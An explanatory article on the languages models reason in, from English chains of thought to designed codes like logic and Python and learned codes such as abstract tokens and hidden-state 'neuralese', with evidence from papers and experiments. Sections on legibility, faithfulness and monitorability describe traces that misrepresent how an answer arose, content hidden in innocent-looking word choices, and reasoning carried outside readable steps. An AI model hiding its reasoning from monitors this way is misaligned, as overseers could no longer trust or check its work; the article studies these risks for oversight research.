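# Learned and Human-Designed Internal Languages for Model Reasoning

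## What an internal language for reasoning is

A large language model usually does better on problems that take several steps, such as a proof or a long calculation, if it writes out intermediate results before it answers. An *internal language* is the set of symbols or states, with their conventions of use, in which a model records these results for its own later steps. Current frontier models mostly use English or another natural language, and researchers call the written record a *chain of thought*. An internal language could also be a notation that people designed, such as first-order logic or Python, or a code that developed during training without anyone specifying it. A language that works well for the model may not suit a person who wants to check its work.

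### Tokens, forward passes and hidden states

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its standard form. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The resulting lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position take in information from itself and earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's list separately. The list at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden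 state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

One trip from bottom to top is a *forward pass*, and it yields one new token. The software running the model picks that token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass on the longer text.

A model runs through a fixed number of layers before producing each token, around 100 in modern frontier models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A question that needs ten thousand successive operations gets the same number of layers per token as one that needs ten.

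Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper, describes the trace as working memory. Later positions can use the hidden states of earlier ones, but only in higher layers. A result that exists only near the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which the next pass takes as input. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore go through the text at some point.

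Li and colleagues give the mathematical version. Without a chain of thought, the network's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Writing T tokens raises that limit to T. They prove that a transformer with constant depth and constant numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a shallow logic circuit can solve in parallel. Given T steps, and embeddings whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰.

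They also trained transformers on tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, such as composing permutations and repeated squaring. With a chain of thought, the models succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, but without one they needed great depth or failed. The proof covers what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training will find that setting. It also doesn't require the written tokens to be words.

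An older measurement on a trained model is consistent with this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts that the success rate of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain of string manipulations.

The standard design has a fixed depth, but some other designs do not. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) covered reports that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, sends hidden states through its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that such a model would keep its chain of thought but could do more reasoning without it, and that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. If the reports are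 right, the model's *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation it can perform without passing through a readable step, is greater than its layer count suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, other things being equal.

### Symbols, conventions and a user

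A language has symbols, conventions for using them, and a user. The user of an internal language for reasoning is the model itself, which writes a trace and uses it as input to later passes. A person may also read the trace, but the computation doesn't require a human reader.

Internal languages differ first in where their conventions come from. In a *designed code*, such as first-order logic or Python, people fixed the symbols and their meanings in advance. An *inherited language* is a natural language that a model reasons in because its developers pretrained it on human text. In an *emergent code*, the conventions arose from training pressure, though people may have supplied the symbols. For example, *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes adding 64 *abstract tokens*, vocabulary items with no prior meaning, to existing models and letting training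 determine how the models use them.

An internal language can be discrete or continuous. English, Python and abstract tokens are all discrete because each step selects one item from a finite list. In a continuous medium, the model skips this selection and feeds its internal numbers into the next step. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form of this process. At step t, the model computes a hidden state hₜ from the prompt and the latent inputs so far, and the next input is eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ), where g either leaves the hidden state unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens. The research systems Coconut and CODI work this way, and people often use the informal name *neuralese* for such a medium. The two kinds of medium differ greatly in capacity, since a choice among 64 tokens carries at most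 six bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

Actual traces tend to mix the types. A model that works through a word problem in English will switch to algebra halfway. People designed algebraic notation for one another, but the model inherits it from the same pretraining text as English.

Reinforcement learning produces a less visible mixture. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a well-rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues observe that training treats the trace much as it treats hidden states, because nobody grades the trace directly and it changes only through its contribution to the answer. The trace's English starts out inherited but may become partly emergent if a word or phrase acquires a use that ordinary speakers would not recognise. Researchers call this gradual departure *language drift*, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier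 experiments in which models fine-tuned on outcome rewards did move away from legible English. Pretraining works against this drift, since it leaves a model with strong habits of using words as people use them.

### One problem in three media

A car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, stops there for 30 minutes, and drives back at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes 4 hours. How far is it from A to B?

In English, the reasoning might go like this. The car rests for half an hour, so it drives for three and a half hours, or 210 minutes. Each kilometre takes one minute at 60 km/h and 45 seconds at 80 km/h, so each kilometre of distance takes 1.75 minutes out and back. The distance is therefore 210 divided by 1.75, or 120 km.

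In algebra, with d for the distance in kilometres:

d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4

The two fractions add up to 7d/240, which must equal 3.5, so d = 120. The line is far shorter than the paragraph because the conventions convey some of what the paragraph has to spell out. Anyone who knows the conventions can check each step without knowing who wrote it or why, and so can a computer program.

The third medium is a string of abstract tokens. Ramji and colleagues use this same car problem to illustrate their method, and between a marker that opens the trace and a marker that closes it they print the following:

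C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F

The answer, 120 km, comes after the string. The letters are only labels, and the researchers could have numbered the tokens 1 to 64 instead. No dictionary translates AE as the speed or F as the rest at B. F occurs twice, which might mean that one operation happens twice, that F is a common filler, or nothing that has a name in English. The string is also tidier than real output. The sampled traces in the paper's appendix often contain long runs of a single repeated token, which makes it even less plausible that each token matches one step of the algebra. In a post about the work, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo acknowledge that they cannot yet monitor such traces in terms a person could follow.

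### The trace as a latent variable

One formula covers all three versions. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and z for the trace. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In words, the probability of an answer is a sum over every trace the model might write. Each trace contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability of the answer given that trace. Statisticians call the trace z a *latent variable*, a quantity that comes between the input and the output but is not recorded in the data.

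Suppose that on the car problem a model sets up the right equation with probability 0.8 and then answers 120 with probability 0.95. Otherwise it forgets the rest stop, which leads to about 137 km, but it still answers 120 with probability 0.05. The probability of the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explicitly distinguishes this from the probability that the same model would give to 120 if it had to answer at once. Generating z first helps, according to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), when the step from x directly to y is harder to model than the steps from x to z and from z to y.

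Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a realistic model. The IBM work uses 64 abstract tokens and traces of up to 128 tokens, which allows about 10²³¹ possible traces. Training methods therefore use samples. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) shows that when a fixed rule extracts the answer from the trace, training should raise the probability of each trace in proportion to p(z | x, y), the probability of that trace given the prompt and the correct answer. In a continuous medium such as Coconut's, the sum has only one term because the prompt fully determines the hidden states that the model feeds back to itself.

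The formula does not require z to be readable. A trace is useful if the model can produce it from x and it makes the right y more likely, and the thirteen abstract tokens can meet both conditions as well as the equation can. Any preference for readable traces comes from p(z | x), because a model pretrained on human text initially puts nearly all of that probability on traces that look like human text. Korbak and colleagues call this a "natural language prior" and make it half of their externalized reasoning property, which holds that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can, by default, understand what it writes there. The architecture supports the first claim, but the second depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and the paper concedes that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings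 that no one can decode.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

When people call a model's reasoning transparent they may mean any of three properties.

*Legibility* is how well a reader other than the model can follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) grades it from 0, for unintelligible text, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. The intended reader is a person with the same language abilities as the user, so a complete solution of the car problem in Basque scores 0 if the user asked in English. That solution can still get full marks for what the paper calls coverage, which is whether all the necessary steps are there.

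*Faithfulness* is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model saw the car problem during pretraining and simply recalls "120 km", then writes out the equation as if it had calculated the answer. Every line is legible and correct, but the trace misrepresents where the answer came from. Davies and Bearman list two other ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may need the extra forward passes it gets from writing, while the words reflect nothing of what those passes compute, or it may hide content in innocent-looking word choices. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can yet read the internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

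OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is a person or, more often, another model. Monitorability does not require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits a step the model performed, but any monitor that knows the fact can still follow the reasoning.

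Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might be monitorable. The model may need to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, and it may tend to do so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to. The tendency is a weaker basis for oversight because training could remove it without any loss of ability. The car problem may well be one of the easier tasks for a large model.

A readable trace also does not guarantee successful monitoring. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, it chose the right verdict 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been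 right 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. The study tested only one jury on 59 cases, and two human experts given the same material agreed only moderately, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the failure. In a second study, the researchers gave models misleading hints from a supposed authority, and a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed. A rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so it is unclear whether the written reasoning contributed anything.

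## The theoretical case for and against a designed code

People can read a designed code because its designers meant them to. The model that reasons in it is a different sort of user, and a notation may serve people well and the model badly. The argument for expecting a mismatch has four premises and a modest conclusion:

1. The value of a code depends on who writes it and who reads it.
2. People who design codes optimise for human needs, such as readability, ease of checking and compactness on the page.
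3. A model's skill with a code comes from its training data.
4. People size the steps of a notation for human working memory, and such steps need not match what a model computes in one forward pass.
5. Therefore a designed code need not suit a model.

The "need not" in the conclusion above is weaker than "cannot". It means only that a notation's success with people is not enough reason to expect success with a model. If a model used even one designed code well, "cannot" would be false, but the conclusion would still hold.

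### Support for the premises

The usual measure of information ignores the reader. Shannon's mutual information between a message and a fact is the amount that a reader with unlimited computing power could learn about the fact from the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that by this measure an intercepted message in cipher is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text. Their alternative starts from a set V of prediction rules that a given reader is able to carry out. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, measured as −log of the probability assigned to the truth, that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. The usable information is the difference:

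I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For a reader who cannot break the cipher, this quantity is close to zero for the encrypted message and much higher for the decrypted one. A person and a model have different sets V, so its value for the same trace can differ between them, as premise 1 requires.

The definition also explains why writing a trace is useful. The statement of the car problem already determines the answer, 120 km, so the working adds no information in Shannon's sense about it. But Xu and colleagues show that computation can create usable information, and a line of algebra does this for a model that could not get from the question to the answer in one pass.

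Python illustrates premise 2, the one about designers. In *AI Coders Are Among Us*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for elements of Python's grammar that help human readers but not the machine that runs the program. They found line breaks, indentation, spaces around operators, and the colon that ends the first line of an "if" statement, which a parser could do without. They then wrote SimPy, a version of Python that drops or shortens these elements while keeping the same underlying program structure. SimPy uses 8.6% to 34.7% fewer tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Since SimPy is also a designed code, premise 2 describes designers' habits and could stop being true if they started designing for models.

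Text with fewer characters can take more tokens. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) reports an observation by Haupt, who has proposed a programming language for AI agents, that common English words often take fewer tokens than programmers' abbreviations. He gives the example of Rust's keyword "fn", which he says is less efficient for a model than "function". Such comparisons depend on the tokenizer.

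Premise 3 has some direct support. *Token Sugar* (2025) introduced a shorthand for frequent patterns in program code, and a model that had never trained on the shorthand did much worse when its prompt used it. Adding examples to the prompt recovered less than four percentage points. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that coding agents use the fewest tokens in Python, and that they sometimes work around an unfamiliar language by writing a Python prototype first. The prototypes suggest that agents use fewer tokens in Python because they are familiar with it, though Python's brevity may explain part of the difference.

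The premise about step size has the least supporting evidence. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of the debate over whether models will stop reasoning in text, puts a forward pass at up to about 500 serial operations. Its example is Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers of five operations each, or 470 in total. Nobody knows how many of these operations correspond to a line of algebra. A person solving the car problem writes 7d/240 = 3.5 on one line and d = 120 on the next, but a large model may well do both in a single pass. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers, however, can be written as a single line and may need many passes. A notation can therefore require more steps than the model needs in one place and too few in another.

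### The cost of coding for the wrong frequencies

Information theory gives one kind of mismatch an exact price. Suppose that reasoning consists of a few kinds of step, and that kind i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the steps a model actually takes. A designer who expects the fractions qᵢ instead will give short codewords to the steps expected to be common. The ideal length for kind i is log₂(1/qᵢ) bits. Stanford's *EE376A Course Notes* derive the average length L that results:

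L = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ)
 = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)
 = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true frequencies, and no unambiguously decodable code has a shorter average length. KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the designer's expectations are right and positive otherwise. In the notes, this divergence is called the "cost of mismatch".

Suppose there are four kinds of step, with true frequencies p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8). A designer with no opinion about frequencies would give each a two-bit codeword, which amounts to assuming q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The table compares this uniform code with one fitted to p and one fitted to a user with the reverse frequencies, q = (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2).

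| Kind of step | True frequency | Uniform code | Code fitted to p | Code fitted to the opposite habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 | 111 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 | 0 |
| Average bits per step | | 2 | 1.75 | 2.625 |

The fitted code averages ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per step, which equals the entropy. The uniform code wastes 0.25 bits per step, and the last code wastes 0.875, which makes its traces 50% longer than necessary. A code tuned to someone else's habits can be worse than an untuned one, which is the risk of giving a model a notation that suits human reasoning.

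The formula assumes that the designer and the model divide reasoning into the same kinds of step. If a step the model would find useful has no codeword, changing the codeword lengths won't add one. The formula also counts bits, but a model runs a forward pass for each token, whether the token is common or rare, so the relevant measure is tokens per step. Developers build tokenizers to encode human text in few tokens, so the ordinary vocabulary already favours human phrasing. Until someone measures p and q for actual reasoning, the formula shows that a mismatch makes the code less efficient, but not by how much.

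### Short codes can be hard to learn

The same example shows that a code that wastes no bits removes the ones a learner could have used to work out its conventions. When a long run of steps is written in the fitted code, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so someone who did not know where the codewords begin could not tell the bits from coin tosses. In the uniform code, half of all pairs are 00, so the pattern stays visible.

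*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) tested whether a language model can learn from heavily compressed text. The researchers trained a small model to predict text one byte at a time and used its predictions for arithmetic coding, which comes close to the shortest possible encoding. They split the resulting bits into tokens and trained a second, larger model on them, but it did no better than chance. The result was the same when the compressor used only letter frequencies, not context, which suggests that the coding procedure itself was the obstacle. To follow the stream, a model has to track a high-precision number across a long context, and the same token stands for different text each time it occurs.

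Learning became possible when the researchers restarted the compressor at short, regular intervals. In their best setting, each token covered a self-contained 16-bit window. Models trained this way beat models that read raw bytes but did worse than models of the same size trained on ordinary tokens. The researchers suspect that ordinary tokens work better because each one corresponds to much the same text every time.

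These experiments concern text that models read and continue, so applying them to reasoning traces is an extrapolation. They do weaken the assumption that a shorter code is better, whether the code is emergent or designed. A useful internal language needs stable symbols as well as brevity.

### Raw capacity and usable information

Any code made of symbols appears to have far less capacity than hidden states. Each choice among 64 abstract tokens carries six bits, so a trace at the 128-token maximum that Ramji and colleagues set carries 768 bits. A single hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, about 85 times as much. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a similar calculation for ordinary text from the forecasting scenario AI 2027, in which a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens gives 16.6 bits per token and feeding hidden states back could transmit over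 1,000 times more. At that rate, matching the raw capacity of the 65,536-bit hidden state takes nearly 4,000 tokens of text.

The 6-bit figure covers only the symbol's identity and omits the information that later positions can get by attending to the hidden states computed at the symbol's position. The IBM training method is designed to use this channel.

The 65,536-bit figure, by contrast, overstates the usable capacity because it counts every pattern the numbers could take, including patterns that the next layers cannot tell apart or act on. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that encodes an answer in a highly nonlinear form may hold a lot of information about it but little that is usable.

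Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much a model can recover from one vector. They froze the language model Llama-3.1-8B, placed a single trainable vector of 4,096 numbers in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced the text. This worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. Since the model could have guessed many of those tokens without the vector, the researchers also computed how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. For passages from books, the average was about 4,866 bits, roughly 7% of the vector's raw capacity. Strings of random words reached their limit at 792 tokens but gave a similar number of bits, so the limit seems to depend on how much information the text contains, not on its length.

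Even that 7% overstates what a model could reason with. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the original test, which supplied the correct preceding text at every token. When the model had to continue from its own output, a mistake in the first token or two usually ruined the rest, and accuracy on 1,568-token passages fell from almost 100% to an average of 40%. They still stored about 4,400 bits by adding one token at a time and requiring perfect reproduction. When they put these vectors in front of ordinary test questions, multiple-choice scores fell moderately, even with the original passage still in the prompt, and the model almost lost the ability to write out answers. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards one string and does not give it information that it can use flexibly.

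Both experiments used frozen models and an external optimiser to find each vector. A model trained to write and read its own hidden states might use them better, so neither result is an upper limit on latent reasoning. But a model working on a problem has no such optimiser, and the raw count is not a forecast of ability.

A narrow channel may even help, because choosing a token rounds the model's state to one of a fixed set of options and so discards small errors that a continuous medium would pass on to the next step. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this among the possible reasons people rely on language, and one of its readers adds that rigid logical operations may be hard to represent in hidden states. These points favour discrete codes generally, whether designed or learned.

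### Replies on behalf of human and formal languages

The pretraining reply is based on the vast amount of human writing in a model's training data. *13 Arguments* credits James Chua with the idea that natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that any small change to it makes things worse. Human texts spell out reasoning in words, and nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in continuous states. A model also has to deliver essays, emails and code, so thinking in very different concepts would add a translation step. Astral Codex Ten gives a related reason why developers don't simply let a model loop its hidden states until it has an answer. The model learned to use a chain of thought partly by reading people's. One early result fits this reply. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Coconut, which reasons in hidden states, got 34% on elementary maths problems, against 43% for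 its competitor. Hao, who led the work, suspects that Coconut would have done better if it had learned latent reasoning from the start, instead of being converted from a standard pretrained model.

Defenders of a designed code can reply that, because skill comes from training data, a code shaped by human needs can suit a model trained on enough human text. How much this helps a designed code depends on how much of that code the model has seen. Python and school algebra benefit a great deal, but a new notation benefits only from the features it shares with them. The advantage also depends on how developers train their models. According to *13 Arguments*, laboratories until recently used about 100 times more computation for pretraining than for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. A familiar code may also be only a local optimum, which is the easiest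 place to start but worse than a medium that longer training could reach.

Another advantage of formal codes is that a machine can run them. When a model writes a Python program, an interpreter carries out the steps, so one line can specify a calculation far too large for one forward pass. This directly weakens the premise about step size, because the model no longer has to be able to carry out each step itself. The interpreter is also a reader in the sense of premise 1, and it needs exact syntax and fixed meanings. A proof checker can reject invalid steps without human review, and training can reward the steps that pass.

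These benefits begin only after the model has translated the problem into the code. If it leaves out the rest stop on the car journey, every later step can still be valid, and a checker will accept a wrong answer. Many questions also have no agreed formal version. The experimental evidence on how often translation fails is mixed. SimPy also suggests that machine checking favours codes with exact meanings but doesn't require the layout and keywords that people find comfortable. Sun and colleagues kept Python's program structure, so a machine can still run SimPy code and convert it back to Python for a person to read.

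Defenders of designed codes can also argue that training can make up for a model's lack of practice. Models that first trained on Python adapted to SimPy with further training, and *Token Sugar* likewise treats dedicated training as the way to get the benefit of its shorthand. This is enough to refute the claim that a designed code cannot suit a model, but not the weaker claim that it need not, since the code did not suit the model before the training. A developer who is willing to train a model on a new notation could also put the same effort into letting a code emerge, though new symbols begin with no meaning and are hard to get started.

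People and the model can share the work of designing a code, so human design and unguided training are not the only options. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), people set only the goal, which is to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy, and the model invents its own vocabulary, grammar and rules of use. The resulting languages range from rigid, machine-like formats to something close to ordinary language. The model writes the rules as text, so a person can inspect them, but the goal does not reward making them easy to follow.

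The remaining reply is that others besides the model can use its trace. If the trace is in a shared code, one model can start a solution and another can finish it, and a person can find the line where it went wrong. *13 Arguments* describes the commercial value of legible traces, which let customers see why a model ignored an instruction and help developers build detectors for misuse. A commenter on the post suggests that a model could review its own legible trace, insert a correction, and train on the improved version.

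This reply relies on the premise that a code's value depends on its users, but counts people as users along with the model. If people have to read the trace, the code has to serve them too, and a notation that uses some extra tokens may still be the best choice overall. The reply gives no reason to think that the model reasons better in such a code, so its force depends on how much ability a developer would give up to keep the trace readable. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would keep traces readable for long if models that reason in hidden states turned out to be much more capable.

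### The "Bitter Lesson" as an analogy

People who expect designed codes to lose to learned ones often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while. Progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, overtake the system. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and Sutton also finds it in speech recognition and computer vision.

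A hand-made reasoning language contains its designers' ideas about how thinking should go, and Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think". If reasoning languages follow the same course as chess programs, training will eventually find a better one than people can specify.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" contrasts knowledge that people build into a system by hand with what the system acquires through search and learning. A language model learns its English from an enormous amount of text, so the contrast does not count against English. It applies mainly to codes that people specify by hand, such as a new logical notation.

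Even in Sutton's examples, the winning systems kept some human specifications. Chess programs searched within the rules of chess, and Sutton notes that modern vision systems retain convolution, a built-in assumption about how images work. A formal language with a proof checker resembles the rules of a game more than advice on how to play it. It fixes which proof steps are valid and leaves the choice of steps to search and learning, so a learned system that searches for proofs in a designed logic is consistent with Sutton's essay.

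The fields in Sutton's history also had a single measure of success, such as winning the game or recognising the word, and nobody needed to follow the machine's working. An overseer who reads a chain of thought needs to follow it, however much computing power increases. Finally, Sutton is writing about the long run. He says that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so his essay cannot settle whether a particular model today will reason better in Python, in English or in a code of its own.

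## Experiments in which people chose the language

If a designed code need not suit a model, then changing only the code should sometimes change how many problems the model solves. Researchers have tried this with formal logics, Python, natural languages other than English, and the written record of a search algorithm. The results are hard to compare because some experiments give the model a program that does the reasoning for it, while others leave all the reasoning to the model.

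### Translating puzzles into formal logic

In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) gave models logic puzzles in English, each with one worked example of a translation into a formal language. The model translated the puzzle, and then a *symbolic solver*, a conventional program that applies the rules of logic exactly, derived the answer. Because the solver does the deduction, the experiment measures how well a model writes in a formal language, which may differ from how well it reasons in one.

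A typical puzzle states that Wren is a tumpus, that each tumpus is a wumpus and that no wumpus is metallic, and asks whether it is true that Wren is not metallic. In Answer Set Programming (ASP), a language for problems made of facts and rules, the rule about metal becomes

-metallic(X) :- wumpus(X).

The symbol ":-" means "if", so X is not metallic if X is a wumpus. The researchers compared ASP with Pyke, a Python tool whose rules take a longer if-then form. They tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on two sets of generated puzzles, ProntoQA and ProofWriter.

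They also varied the worked example. The first version used numbered labels instead of names, so the rule above read `-p3(X) :- p1(X)`. The second restored the names, the third also marked the translation as program code, and the fourth added comments taken from the puzzle. On ProntoQA, accuracy with ASP was 42.4%, 70.4%, 81.2% and 95.6%, in that order. With Pyke, it was 41.6%, 75.4%, 93.8% and 91.0%.

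The paper's abstract reports a difference of 49.26 percentage points in execution accuracy, meaning accuracy on the puzzles whose translation the solver could run. That figure compares ASP with numbered labels to ASP with comments, so it measures the value of extra information in the prompt, not a gap between languages. When Pyke and ASP had equal help, the largest gaps in overall accuracy were 12.6 points in Pyke's favour on ProntoQA and 11.8 points in ASP's favour on ProofWriter.

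The effect of the labels is more informative than the comparison between the two languages. Replacing numbered labels such as "p1" with the original names, such as "wumpus", raised accuracy on ProntoQA by 28 points in ASP and 34 in Pyke, even though a solver treats the two alike and "wumpus" is a nonsense word. On ProofWriter the gain was only about five points. Names and comments are meant for human readers, but here they also helped the model, probably because it could copy words from the puzzle instead of keeping track of which number stood for which word. On ProofWriter, 95% of the ASP translations with numbered labels ran without error, but only 52% of those gave the right answer, so the mistakes were mostly in content rather than grammar.

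The claimed 50-point lead over earlier methods on ProofWriter is harder to interpret, because the ordinary prompts used as a baseline scored about 19%, below the 33% or so that guessing would give.

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, extended the comparison to seven models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They added first-order logic, written either in its own notation (FOL) or in that of NLTK, a Python toolkit. A parser converts FOL into NLTK formulas before the same theorem prover runs them, so the two differ in little except notation. The researchers tested every language with the same eight styles of prompt.

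Overall accuracy in this pipeline is the share of translations that the solver can run multiplied by the share of those that lead to the right answer. Averaged over all models, prompt styles and the two sets of generated puzzles, it was 65.3% for FOL, 60.4% for NLTK, 53.9% for ASP and 45.8% for Pyke, with standard errors between 2.5 and 2.9 points. The model-by-model averages vary far more:

| Model | Pyke | ASP | NLTK | FOL |
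|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 39.9 | 35.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama-8B | 20.8 | 6.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 1.4 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 53.4 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (longer output limit) | 77.3 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 85.5 |

These rows average 63.2% for NLTK and 51.1% for ASP, slightly different from the paper's overall figures. The languages rank in the same order, but the gap between the two notations for first-order logic shrinks to about two points, well within the margin of error. The gap between first-order logic and Pyke is large enough to take seriously. However, no language is best for every model, and several leads in the table are too small to trust.

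Beiser and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much of each language was in the models' training data, but they did not test this. The errors they describe are consistent with that explanation. ASP has two kinds of negation, written "-" and "not", and models combined them in statements that ASP does not allow. In Pyke, models left out line breaks. More training on these languages might prevent such mistakes, but a language with two kinds of negation may also be harder to write. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) offer more general support for the training-data explanation in *All Code, No Thought*, where they found that models' skill at reasoning in an unusual written code correlates with how common that code is in pretraining data.

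English did well in the same experiments. DeepSeek-32B reached 99.2% in its best run with plain English prompting and no solver, against 96.0% in its best run with any formal language. The smaller chat models gained more from translation into a formal language. Llama-8B's best score was 68.8% in English and 93.2% in NLTK, although the English score is the best of two runs and the NLTK score the best of 16. Strong models now solve puzzles of this kind in almost any language, so these puzzles no longer show which language works better for them.

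### Prose mixed with Python

*Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much better case for a designed code. Its method, CodeAdapt, lets an ordinary chat model alternate between prose and Python. The model writes some reasoning and, if it chooses, some code. An interpreter runs the code and returns the result, and the model continues for up to ten turns.

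The model also gets two examples of its own earlier work. For each type of task, it attempts five practice problems six times each. The researchers keep the better half of the attempts and test which of them help the model most on the other practice problems. They then put the best two in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

The CodeAdapt experiments compared four chat models with *reasoning models* from the same developers, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought in natural language. The eight tasks ranged from arithmetic and logic puzzles to correcting typos. With CodeAdapt, DeepSeek V3 averaged 67.2%, compared with 54.7% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash (63.9% to 53.0%) and Qwen 2.5 Coder (53.4% to 48.9%) also beat their counterparts, but Qwen 3 scored lower than its counterpart (59.6% to 63.8%). CodeAdapt used 10%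 to 81% fewer tokens than the reasoning models.

Those averages count every problem equally, and more than half come from the two instruction-following tasks. If each task counts equally, CodeAdapt still wins the same three pairs, but DeepSeek V3's lead falls from 12.5 points to 8. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, CodeAdapt averaged 48.8% across the four models, while the reasoning models averaged 71.8%. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because the Gemini comparison sets version 2.0 against a "thinking" model from version 2.5, and the reasoning models apparently had no practice problems.

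Even so, the result shows that a code designed by people can suit a model. The results without worked examples give some support to the claim that such a code won't always do so. With Python and the interpreter but no worked examples, the models averaged 48.3%, barely above the 46.6% they got from prose alone. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player must combine the numbers 1 to 10 to reach a target, Qwen 3 fell from 94.7% in prose to 37.9% with Python. These models had seen a great deal of Python, but writing programs for other people is different from using code to work through a problem.

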